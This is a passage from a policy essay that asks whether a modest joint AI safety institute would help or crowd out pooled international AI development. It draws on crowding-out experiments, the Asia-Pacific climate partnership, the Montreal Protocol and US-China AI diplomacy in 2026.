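What an institute leaves behind could also help governments that do not want to pool. Energia's docking port was meant for a Soviet shuttle, and one of Logsdon and Millar's specialists described China's Shenzhou spacecraft as clearly an upgrade of the Russian Soyuz. A country could likewise use a joint institute's secure computers, testing methods and trained staff for its own frontier project. What survives from a dormant institute makes national development easier as well as pooling, and it favours pooling only if it is more useful to several countries together than to one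 alone.

### The American bar on work with China

Since 2011, American law has prevented NASA from building a similar partnership with China. The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA and the White House's science office to spend money on working "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company" (quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*). NASA may make exceptions only if Congress authorises them and the FBI approves. Frank Wolf, the congressman who proposed the amendment, was concerned about China's treatment of religious minorities and the theft of American technology through hacking (Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities*). Congress has kept the provision in NASA's spending laws, most recently in January 2026 (Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*).

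The law is not a complete ban, but The Space Review reports that it has discouraged nearly all cooperation. When it was unclear how a Chinese crew would get home, people online called for SpaceX to send a Dragon capsule. Rescue was one of the original purposes of the Apollo–Soyuz docking ring, but Dragon and Shenzhou have different docking systems, and any attempt to connect them would have raised concerns about technology transfer and required the two governments to coordinate.

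The Wolf Amendment also complicates science. In 2024 China's Chang'e-6 probe brought back the first samples from the far side of the moon, and China invited researchers from every country to apply to study them. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, said the agency had to make sure that taking part was legal, according to the Chinese newspaper article *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats* (Hu and Tang, 2024). The mission shows that China could advance without NASA's help, but not how much faster it would have advanced with that help.

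Opponents want to repeal the law, but the main pressure in Congress is to enforce it more strictly. In May 2026 a House committee criticised NASA's enforcement and said universities did not seem to check properly whether researchers followed the rules (Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026)). Supporters can point to the committee's concern about partners connected to China's defence industry. They can also argue that the United States loses little by having no shared port ready, since Russia's example suggests that governments can cooperate quickly once they want to.

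That argument is weaker for China than it was for Russia, because American and Chinese engineers would have no earlier joint flight or tested common port to build on. A president making an offer like Clinton's would also need an exception to the law before NASA could begin detailed talks. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, it would stop an American safety institute from running joint tests with a Chinese one. The word "bilaterally" might still leave room for a body with many members, so rivals may find it easier to produce work that later cooperation can use through a wider institute than through one with only the two of them.

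## How a modest institution can weaken demand for a stronger one

ESRO, INTOR and Apollo–Soyuz each helped a later project a little at most, and a joint institute could even make pooled AI development less likely. Suppose a frightening incident leads voters and legislators to press their leaders to act on AI. The leaders set up a joint safety institute, which is cheap and gives them something to announce, and the pressure eases. When pressure builds again years later, the best chance of a pooled project has passed.

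A modest institute may not weaken demand for a stronger one. Leaders may feel little pressure to begin with, the institute may not relieve it, or the pressure may return quickly. Governments may also never have intended to pool their AI development, in which case the institute displaced nothing. Experiments with voters and officials are most informative about whether a modest measure relieves the pressure.

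### Experiments with voters and officials

When a weak measure lowers support for a strong one, researchers call the effect crowding out. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested for it among voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants whether they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described a voluntary promise by companies and asked again. The promise was either weak (containers with 30% recycled content) or strong (70%), and either half or all of the companies made it.

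The promises made all three groups less supportive of government regulation, and the number of companies that joined mattered more than what they promised. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies promised nothing, 16% when every company made a weak promise, and 4% when every company made a strong one. These figures probably exaggerate the change in people's opinions, since a shift of a few points can reverse a close contest. Some people may also have changed their answers because being asked twice suggested that they should.

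If states are like companies in this respect, an institute that every leading AI power joined would reduce pressure for a stronger institution more than one that had fewer members but did more. Voters would notice that all the leading powers had joined, but few would look into what the institute did.

Government policies can crowd each other out too. A nudge steers people's choices without forcing them, such as by signing households up for renewable energy unless they opt out. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers tested whether a nudge reduced support for a stronger measure on the same problem, usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first three rows of the table, some participants could adopt only the tax and others could adopt the nudge as well. In the remaining rows, everyone considered both measures, and the last column shows the results when the nudge came first.

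| Participants | Strong measure | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 members of the public | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 members of the public | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 members of the public | Carbon tax, described as making necessities dearer | 46% | 38% |
| 409 members of the public | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 members of the public | Higher social security tax | 59% | 41% |
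| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 graduates of a public policy school | Higher social security tax | 64% | 54% |

Support fell every time, though any single drop of 10 points or less could be due to chance. Across all the environmental experiments, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly 15 percentage points for a measure that half of people support. The effect also appeared among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, so it is harder to dismiss as a mistake that only uninformed voters make.

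The effect ran in only one direction, since considering the tax first did not make people less willing to adopt the nudge. They therefore weren't simply avoiding two policies on one subject. Participants found the nudge much less painful than the tax and usually thought it at least as effective, although a carbon tax would cut emissions far more. They seem to have hoped that the problem could be solved without much pain.

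### When the effect disappears

In a test with 802 people, a nudge on renewable energy cut support for a carbon tax from 45% to 26%. A nudge on a different problem, retirement saving, left support almost unchanged at 44%.

Ho and colleagues argue that a safety institute and a pooled project do different jobs. Ministers who agree have no reason to think an institute makes a pooled project unnecessary. But a minister who mainly wants to be seen doing something about AI could treat either as enough. The phrase "CERN for AI" makes this easier because it can mean either one.

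The effect also disappeared when people learned how little the nudge would do. Support for the carbon tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when the nudge came first. When the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources, support for the tax was 72%. It was 73% when they pointed out that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither explanation noticeably changed support for the nudge.

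A safety institute could likewise say what its work cannot do, for example that better tests will not stop companies or countries from racing. If people respond as they did in the experiment, the institute would lose little support by saying so. The governments that fund it have less reason to be candid, since they may have founded it partly to show they were dealing with the problem. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies should audit what companies do and tell the public what they find, and they could audit an institute in the same way.

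### Small steps that do not crowd out larger ones

Other research finds that small steps often don't weaken support for larger ones. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own environmentally friendly behaviour rarely lowers support for climate policy and can raise it. Support fell only when people read that individuals instead of industry would bear the policy's costs, and even then not always.

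In a Landcare Research survey of 1,846 New Zealanders who own small rural properties, some respondents first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste as individuals. This lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture but had less effect on their support for biodiversity policy. Rural owners may have expected to bear some of the cost of agricultural policy, which would fit the pattern in *Moderating spillover*. In another experiment, reminding people of the energy they had already saved reduced their support for government action when they thought there had been enough progress.

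AI companies would bear much of the cost of pooled development, so voters may have less reason than these landowners to look for an easier alternative. But the companies would have a strong reason to offer one. They could sincerely support a joint safety institute and still cite it as an alternative whenever someone proposed taking frontier development away from them.

A weak measure can also increase support for a stronger one. Two studies examined how companies' announcements that they had changed a practice affected support for a law requiring everyone to make the same change. The announcements sometimes raised support, though this depended on people's politics. A plausible reason is that the companies had shown the change was practical and drawn attention to the problem. The ban on plastic packaging was different, because it would have made the companies' promises about recycled content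 pointless.

An institute that runs voluntary tests of AI models might build support for making those tests compulsory. It would do less to build support for pooled development, which is a different kind of project.

In the wider literature on environmental behavior, some studies find that people who take one action go on to take more, and others find that they do less. In one case, residents who received a nudge to save water began using more electricity. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting a small action as a step towards a larger goal. Governments could describe a joint institute as the first stage of something bigger, but a second stage is easy to promise, and the promise might relieve the pressure for a stronger institution as much as the institute itself does.

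### How long the pressure stays away

These experiments measured opinions at a single point in time, so they cannot show how long an effect lasts. A minister who avoids a difficult decision this month may still have to make it next year.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how companies, activists and a regulator respond to one another over time. In the model, letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. This is only a mathematical result about companies, but the same trade-off could apply to a safety institute that does useful work cheaply while governments put off deciding whether to pool AI development.

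An institute reduces the chance of a pooled project more if it relieves pressure on governments after every AI incident than if it does so only once. Suppose three incidents each give governments a 20% chance of agreeing on a pooled project. The chance that they agree at least once is about 49%. If founding an institute halves the chance after the first incident only, the total falls to about 42%. If ministers can point to the institute after every incident, and this halves the chance each time, the total falls to about 27%.

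An institute is more likely to weaken demand for a stronger one if it can respond visibly to each new incident, for example by publishing a report, adding a working group or asking for a bigger budget. Schmitter calls this pattern encapsulation.

Some evidence suggests that concern about AI has kept growing despite the International Network. By the summer of 2026, one advocate who lobbies governments on AI safety had counted about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7%, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI. Only a handful had done so in early 2023, and the number had doubled roughly every five and a half months. Interest might have grown faster without the Network, and a legislator who mentions AGI does not necessarily want to pool its development. But the Network is unlikely to have reassured most members of Congress, because most have probably never heard of it.

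The same advocate thought that at least a third of the officials he had met at international forums had not yet grasped even the basic idea of the risk. He raises money to persuade them, but if his impression is roughly right, many governments were under little pressure to begin with. There can also be pressure that a safety institute does nothing to relieve. A country that wants pooled development because it depends on American companies would still depend on them after joining an institute.

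### Shallow agreements between states

Unlike survey respondents, governments have to keep their agreements as well as make them. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. They called an agreement deep if it requires states to do much that they would not otherwise have done, and shallow if it doesn't. The more a state gives up under an agreement, the more it can gain by cheating, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

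Suppose, for example, that each unit of restraint lowers a country's payoff by 3 and raises its partner's by 5. If two countries each restrain themselves by 2 units, each gains 10 from the other's restraint and loses 6 from its own, ending up 4 better off. Either could gain 6 by cheating, but has no reason to if being caught would damage its reputation by 6 or more. An agreement on 10 units would leave each country 20 better off, but cheating would gain it 30, so the agreement would collapse without a penalty at least that large.

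The members of the International Network have kept working together, but mostly on tasks that require little sacrifice, such as dividing up tests and writing guidance. Their good record doesn't show that they would hand over model weights or stop training their own frontier models. Ministers might wrongly conclude from it that trust built through joint tests can replace enforcement. A pooled project designed on that assumption would be fragile.

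Downs and his colleagues did not claim that a shallow agreement blocks a deep one. Without enforcement, a shallow agreement may be the only kind states can keep, and an institute that improved verification could make deeper agreements possible.

"Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism" (1998) argues that an organisation often achieves deeper cooperation if it starts with the most willing states and admits others later than if it starts with everyone. Suppose five states would prefer cooperation at levels 2, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where 0 means none. If all five join at the start and decide by majority, they will settle on 6, the middle preference.

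If the three most eager states start the organisation by themselves, they will settle on 8. The state that prefers 5 will still join, because 8 is closer to its preference than 0, but the state that prefers 2 will stay out. A rule that three of the four members must agree to any change then keeps the level at 8. The organisation ends up with one fewer member and deeper cooperation.

A safety institute looks more impressive as it includes more countries, but its members are likely to agree to do less. Together with the finding that voters care more about breadth than depth, this suggests that a very inclusive institute with a modest agenda is the most likely to substitute for pooled development. A small institute, however, may leave out the rival whose behaviour worries its members most.

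### Empty institutions

Governments sometimes make institutions weak on purpose. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov uses the term "empty institutions" for bodies whose mandates leave them unable to make or carry out policy. One of his examples is the United Nations Forum on Forests, which governments created after failing to agree on a treaty to protect forests. He argues that these institutions hide failed negotiations by giving an impression of progress, and that they weaken demands for real policy.

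The International Network has no power to make policy, but it differs from the forest forum in two ways. Its members use the tests and guidance it produces. It also didn't follow a failed negotiation over a pooled project, because governments had not held one. The Network does not seem to have begun as an excuse, but it could still serve as one, and governments may yet use safety cooperation to make a continued race look responsible.

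A future institute would look much more like Dimitrov's examples if governments founded it after talks on joint development failed and gave it no staff of its own and no right to propose anything further. Observers could then ask which governments had opposed joint development and whether they also wrote the institute's mandate.

### Whether "CERN for AI" is a distraction

Some supporters of a treaty think that proposals for scientific cooperation have already done harm. In 2026, a drafter of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for an international agreement by the end of that year, argued that the idea of a "CERN for AI" was a distraction. The drafter wants governments to agree first on red lines, which are limits that no developer may cross, and then to set up a body like the IAEA to check that developers respect them.

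Part of the campaigner's complaint is that building something together sounds more attractive than banning something, so politicians and advocates are drawn to a CERN for AI even when their main worry is catastrophe. They may then spend their effort on an institution that does little to prevent one.

The campaigner considers three things a CERN for AI could mean. It could merge the leading companies into one project while everyone else paused. This might make AI safer, but the companies' chief executives would probably refuse. It could be a new public laboratory that builds models, the option with the most political support, especially in Europe. Without a pause, the laboratory would be two or three generations behind the leading companies and do little for safety. A CERN for AI could also be a centre for safety research, but without power over companies it would not change their incentives.

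The argument depends on two claims. One is that AI may cause a catastrophe within months or years, so there isn't time for an institution that takes long to produce results. The other is that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research.

Some evidence supports the claim about enforcement. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, gave the best company 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%, so companies could improve a great deal without new research. But 59% is still well short of full marks, and some of what is missing may need research.

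Red lines also require research, because governments would need ways to measure whether a model had crossed one and to check what other countries were training. A joint institute could work on both, and doing so would help the treaty that the campaigner wants.

The campaigner also argues that political agreement usually comes before technical institutions, citing the EU's AI Act, the nuclear treaties and the protection of the ozone layer. The AI Act fits this pattern, since the AI Office that works out its details came afterwards. The nuclear case does not, because governments founded the IAEA more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The ozone case is mixed. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a political agreement, but it mainly committed governments to cooperate on research and monitoring and set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Two years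 later, governments followed this modest step with a strong one, the Montreal Protocol, which set limits.

A modest institution can distract from a stronger one by using up advocates' time, even if it reassures no one. The advocate who counted members of Congress estimates that fewer than five of the main AI safety organisations do any work with the United Nations. If two of them spent a year on the charter of a safety institute, the campaign for red lines could lose a large share of its staff. This problem should shrink as more organisations join in, whereas voters' relief would not depend on the number of lobbyists.

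### Whether there was anything to displace

The main reply to the substitution argument is that governments were not going to do anything stronger anyway. Each experiment on crowding out asked participants about a strong measure as if the government could simply adopt it, but governments don't have that option with pooled AI development, which exists only in proposals from academics and think tanks.

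The reply also applies to red lines. CeSIA, a French organisation that campaigns for them, sought money for diplomatic work in 2026. The first aim was to find a "champion state" to help build towards a UN General Assembly resolution. If the proposal still needed a government to sponsor it, it was not yet on the agenda, so a safety institute can't have displaced it. The campaigner who called CERN a distraction would support merging the companies under a pause if that were possible, but does not expect it to be.

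How much an institute can displace depends on how likely the stronger measure was. Suppose again that the institute's research is worth 3 and a pooled project is worth 100. If pooling had a 2% chance without the institute, ruling it out completely would lose only 2 units in expectation, less than the research is worth. The loss could exceed 3 only if the chance of pooling was above 3%. But if pooling were worth 1,000, a chance above 0.3% would be enough, so someone who thinks the stakes are that high cannot dismiss the problem just because pooling is unlikely.

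An option that is not on offer can become available later. The space shuttle's docking with Mir was not on offer in July 1991 and was agreed eleven months later. If a serious accident made pooled development possible for a few months, an existing institute could weaken demand for it considerably, even if the institute had displaced nothing before, because ministers would have a ready alternative that required no negotiation with the companies.

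A government that says a stronger measure is impossible may itself be preventing it. A minister who opposes pooled development can call it unrealistic and propose an institute as the practical choice. Records of the negotiations would help settle whether this had happened, especially if they showed a government withdrawing support for a larger project once the smaller one was available.

A new safety institute would be most likely to displace a stronger institution in Europe. A proposed European laboratory that would build its own models has political support, including from European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and the Centre for Future Generations has published a costed plan for one. If European governments had money for only one new AI institution, they could fund a safety institute instead of the laboratory. It is less clear whether this would be a loss, since the laboratory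 might not reach the frontier.

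## Climate technology partnerships as alternatives to binding limits

Climate diplomacy provides a real case, unlike the crowding-out experiments. In July 2005 the United States, Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. The partnership, which lasted nearly six years, was meant to help companies develop and share cleaner technology. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had come into force less than six months before the announcement. The United States and Australia were the main developed countries that had refused to ratify it.

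The climate case is an indirect guide to pooled AI development because the stronger measure was a set of binding limits rather than a joint project. But both binding limits and pooled development would require governments to give up freedom they keep when they join a research body.

### What the partners set up

The partnership's six founders accounted for more than half of the world's population, economy and energy use, and Canada joined them in 2007. The founders formed eight task forces of officials and companies. Three covered energy supply (cleaner fossil fuels, power generation, and renewables), and the other five covered aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining and steel.

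The 2006 *Charter* of the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate made cooperation voluntary and not legally binding, and it set no emissions targets, deadlines or penalties. Each government chose how far to take part and normally paid its own costs. A committee decided by consensus, and a member could leave with 90 days' notice. The US government ran the administrative office, and officials lent to the office stayed on their own employers' payrolls.

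The seven governments committed about $200 million, including $65 million from the United States, according to *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* (Yu, 2019). By 2009 the partnership had endorsed 175 projects, so the average was a little over $1 million per project. Only 5% of the first projects involved technological research, demonstration or deployment. Most of the others gathered and spread information. Japanese cement experts, for example, visited factories in China and India and advised them on saving energy. More than 1,500 researchers and engineers took part in another cement project, but nobody checked afterwards how much their companies had improved.

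### Complement or competitor

The partners said their work would "complement, but not replace, the Kyoto Protocol". Yu argues that the American and Australian governments accepted this wording partly to bring in Japan, which had ratified the Protocol. The partners also promised that their work would be "consistent" with the 1992 UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent treaty, but did not promise the same for Kyoto. Robert Zoellick, the American deputy secretary of state, called the focus on technology a "better way" than Kyoto's requirements.

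McGee and Taplin (2014), in *The Asia-Pacific partnership and market-liberal discourse in global climate governance*, tested the partners' claim by comparing the ideas behind the two arrangements. Under the UN process, governments were expected to intervene and richer countries to do more, whereas the partnership relied on markets and treated its members alike. They concluded that the two were in significant tension. This makes the partnership a rival in principle, but it does not show whether any government did less because of it.

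Lawrence (2009), in *Australian climate policy and the Asia Pacific partnership on clean development*, describes the partnership as part of Australian prime minister John Howard's strategy to show some movement on climate change while postponing serious action.

The partners' ambition was modest, judging by the economic study they used to support their approach. Australian government economists estimated that better technology could make global emissions in 2050 about 23% lower than they would otherwise be, but that emissions would still more than double from their level at the time.

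In *Is the Asia-Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?*, the political scientist Aynsley Kellow defends the partnership, arguing that Kyoto had already failed because important countries had no commitments and many of those that did were not meeting them. He argues that the partnership at least brought the largest emitters together. China and India had no limits under Kyoto, so for them a technology partnership added something without replacing a binding limit. If Kyoto was as weak as Kellow argues, any government that used the partnership to avoid it also did less harm than if it had avoided a strong treaty.

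The partnership could also have become a stepping stone. Taplin and McGee (2010), in *The Asia‐Pacific Partnership*, suggested that members could link the emissions trading schemes that five of them were then preparing. In such schemes, governments cap total emissions and companies trade permits under the cap, so linking them would have turned a voluntary partnership into one with limits, but this never happened.

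### What happened when governments changed

President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001 and Howard did so in 2002, both before the partnership existed, so it could have made it easier to keep refusing but could not have caused the refusals. *Domestic influences on the Howard Government's climate policy* (2008) found that the main domestic influences in Australia were the expected cost of cutting emissions, the government's values and the fossil fuel lobby. All three could explain both Howard's refusal to ratify and his support for a voluntary partnership, so he would probably have refused even without the partnership.

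If the partnership relieved public pressure in Australia, it did not do so for long. In June 2007, less than eighteen months after the launch in Sydney, Howard promised a national emissions trading scheme. In November he lost an election in which climate change was a key issue. His successor, Kevin Rudd, began the process of ratifying Kyoto on his first day in office.

Ratifying Kyoto was a fairly easy test, however, because Australia's target allowed its emissions to rise to 8% above their 1990 level. Making companies pay for their emissions was harder. The Senate rejected Rudd's emissions trading scheme twice in 2009. A later Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a conservative government abolished it in 2014. Party politics can explain the abolition, but the partnership cannot, because it had closed by then.

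Rudd kept Australia in the partnership but reduced Australian funding for it. According to Lawrence, he stayed in because industry supported the partnership and it gave Australia a link to China and India, whose cooperation he needed in the UN talks. The partnership's charter had barely changed, but what had been an alternative to binding limits under Howard now accompanied them.

American policy followed a similar pattern. Barack Obama's administration wanted a new global agreement, and in 2010 it launched the Clean Energy Ministerial, a forum in which governments share policies and technology. The forum took over some of the partnership's projects and methods, but its members did not present it as a rival to the UN talks. The partnership closed in April 2011.

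Japan provides the best evidence of a wider effect. At the 2007 UN conference in Bali, its negotiators used arguments like the partnership's to propose targets for individual industries instead of binding national ones. In 2010 Japan refused new Kyoto limits for the years after 2012, though it had other reasons to do so, since the Protocol did not bind the United States or China, its largest competitors. Canada withdrew from Kyoto in 2012, but its Conservative government had said before joining the partnership that it could not meet the Canadian target.

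Yu concludes that the partnership failed to discredit government action on climate change, and so did not do the harm its critics feared. That conclusion rests on official documents and earlier studies, which cannot show what members would have done without it. The partnership may also have helped make voluntary approaches respectable. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. But the US Senate's hostility to binding targets and China's refusal to accept them would probably have pushed negotiators toward this approach anyway.

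In Australia, the partnership's effect depended mostly on who governed. A government that already opposed limits could use the partnership as an excuse, but one that wanted them could ratify without leaving it. The effect on public demand for limits seems to have been weak or short-lived. One election in one country cannot show which, since voters might have pushed Howard out of his position even sooner if he had had no partnership to point to.

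The partnership may also have been a poor substitute because it did so little. Yu thinks stronger support from companies and governments would have made it harder to close. In a 2011 survey, 88% of responding participants were willing to continue successful projects without it, but companies had seen few direct or short-term gains. A better-funded partnership might have had defenders who preferred it to binding limits. This fits Schmitter's view that an institution's satisfied clients resist anything larger. It also suggests that a safety institute whose services AI companies valued highly would be a more durable substitute for pooled development than the climate partnership was for binding limits.

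### Why research needs a reason to adopt it

In the 2000s, the economist Scott Barrett asked whether governments could avoid the problems of the Kyoto Protocol by agreeing to develop new technology together. A treaty that limits emissions is hard to enforce because each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. Barrett argued that clean technology has the same problem if it costs more than the dirty kind. Governments can share the cost of inventing it, but each still has a reason to let others adopt it instead, so cooperation on research can fail even when the research succeeds.

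Suppose ten countries jointly invent a clean technology. Using it costs each country 5, and every country that uses it gives all ten a benefit of 1. If all of them use it, each receives 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. But a country deciding alone pays 5 and receives only 1 from its own decision, so it does better by not using the technology, whatever the others do. All ten reason the same way, and none of them uses it. If governments foresee this, they have little reason to pay for the research.

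More research helps only if it greatly reduces the cost. Each country gains 1 from using the technology, so at a cost of 3 it would still lose 2, while at a cost below 1 it would adopt the technology without a treaty. At costs between 1 and 3, governments need a rule with penalties, or payments to countries that adopt.

Barrett found one important exception, for technologies that become more attractive as more countries use them. Suppose a technology brings each country that adopts it a benefit of 1, and adopting it costs 5, minus 1 for every other country that uses it. Once five countries have adopted it, a sixth can do so for free, so the rest will follow. An agreement then has to bring in only the first five.

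Barrett's example is pollution from oil tankers. Early treaties limited how much oil ships could discharge, but nobody could monitor discharges at sea. Governments later required separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews no longer filled oil tanks with water and pumped the dirty mixture overboard. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port and turn away ships that lacked them. As more ports applied the rule, shipowners had more reason to comply.

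The Asia-Pacific Partnership fits Barrett's argument fairly well. Advice on saving energy can spread without a treaty, because a factory that follows it may spend less on fuel. Carbon capture, which the partners also wanted to develop, adds to a power station's costs, so a company has little reason to install it unless a law requires it or emissions carry a price. But the partnership is an imperfect test of the argument, because it funded so little research that there was not much to adopt.

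Much of an AI safety institute's work would fall into the same two groups. Common testing methods become more useful as more governments accept them, so they may spread once a few large markets have adopted them. But a company that uses a safeguard that makes its model slower or less capable loses customers to companies that don't, so an institute could invent an excellent safeguard of this kind that no company adopts.

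A pooled project would solve part of this problem, since it could require its own developers to use the safeguards, but developers outside it could still ignore them. Regulation could impose the same requirement on companies without governments building anything together, so if an institute's best ideas went unused, that would be a reason to consider binding rules before pooling.

### Research beside a binding agreement

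On the first day of the Paris climate conference in November 2015, twenty governments launched Mission Innovation, promising to double their public spending on clean energy research over five years. Many of the leaders who launched it were also negotiating the Paris Agreement, and they presented the two as parts of one effort. A decade earlier, Bush and Howard had instead used research to explain why they refused an agreement.

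Mission Innovation's members increased their research spending but fell well short of the doubling they had pledged. Barrett's argument suggests this would happen, because each government would also like others to pay for research that anyone can use, and the pledge had no penalties. Mission Innovation did not seem to weaken the Paris Agreement, though a research pledge is unlikely to have much effect on an agreement that lets countries set their own targets.

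The United States remained in Mission Innovation, which was founded alongside the Paris Agreement, after Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave the agreement. A government could likewise leave a future AI treaty, stay in the joint safety institute, and cite its membership as proof that it still took the risks seriously.

### Research inside a binding agreement

The Montreal Protocol mainly limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It required governments to reassess the limits at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. The panels now cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Engineers from companies that use the chemicals sit on the technology panel's committees, so governments can learn from them which substitutes work.

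Two features of the Protocol gave the panels' findings practical force:

- Governments could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a large majority vote, and the change bound every member without a new round of ratification.
- Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join and companies a reason to find substitutes.

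The original Montreal Protocol would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1989 the technical experts reported that industry could do without nearly all of them by 2000. Governments agreed the next year to phase them out by that date, and in 1992 brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

The panels probably deserve only part of the credit. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and were close to developing substitutes. Scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole before governments signed the Protocol. In 1988, before the panels had reported, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Frontier AI also has few producers, but there is no substitute that would let them stop making it.

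Because of the ozone panels, governments regularly had to compare the limits with the latest evidence. When the panels found a cheaper and cleaner process, the finding went to a meeting that could require countries to use less of the old chemical. The Asia-Pacific Partnership's task forces could also find such a process, but its members did not have to act on it.

### Whether the order matters

These cases suggest that research inside a binding agreement leads to stronger action than research offered in place of one. Part of the difference arises because governments that want limits are more likely to create panels to support them, while governments that oppose limits are more likely to offer research as an alternative. For example, moving the Asia-Pacific Partnership's task forces into the Kyoto Protocol would not have made Bush ratify it.

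Research that precedes an agreement can look the same, while it is under way, as research that replaces one. The Vienna Convention of 1985, a treaty on protecting the ozone layer, might have seemed like a substitute in its first year. But the governments that adopted it also asked for further talks on CFCs, aiming to agree a protocol in 1987, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol that year.

There is no binding international agreement for the International Network to support. However, the European Union, one of its members, legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. European regulators can use the Network's methods when they apply this law, much as governments used the ozone panels' advice. The research can therefore inform binding rules for companies, including foreign ones that sell in Europe, but this does not commit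 any government to share control of frontier AI.

For the members as a group, the Network's work could still either precede a stronger agreement or replace one. The Vienna Convention's members had set a date for their next negotiation, while the next step the Network has announced is guidance on testing AI agents.

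## Whether safety cooperation helps states justify racing

George W. Bush and John Howard used a research partnership to defend their refusal of binding climate limits. Governments could use joint AI safety work in the same way, to make a race for more capable models look responsible. Joint work could also speed up the race even if no one used it as an excuse, because governments that think AI has become safer may build it faster. Either effect could occur without the other, since the first depends on what voters and other countries will accept and the second on what a government chooses for itself.

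The best recent test of whether safety cooperation makes racing look responsible is US-China diplomacy in 2026, when the two governments discussed AI safety while competing over AI. The test is indirect because they had no joint institute and did no research together.

### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on AI in May 2024. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports.

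After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and a communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, not only AI that is smarter than people. The White House did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

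By mid-November the channel was still not working. The two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting cited by the US government broadcaster VOA (2026). Earlier direct lines had a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

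Even with a working line, the American and Chinese governments could be willing to warn each other and still lack the information to do so. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many Chinese experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models.

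### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the week before that the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. In the days before the meeting, the US government also took two steps to protect its lead.

On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Six of the ten signatories, including the United States, also belong to the International Network. Many of the governments that test AI together are therefore also organising to keep AI technology from rivals. A Chinese foreign ministry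 spokesperson said Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

The other step was a rule on renting computing power. American controls had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely, in data centres elsewhere. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H200 chips, the most advanced chips China can buy under licence.

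The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to five more countries, including Singapore, which had just signed the supply-chain declaration. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's Treasury was therefore leading the safety dialogue and tightening chip controls in the same week.

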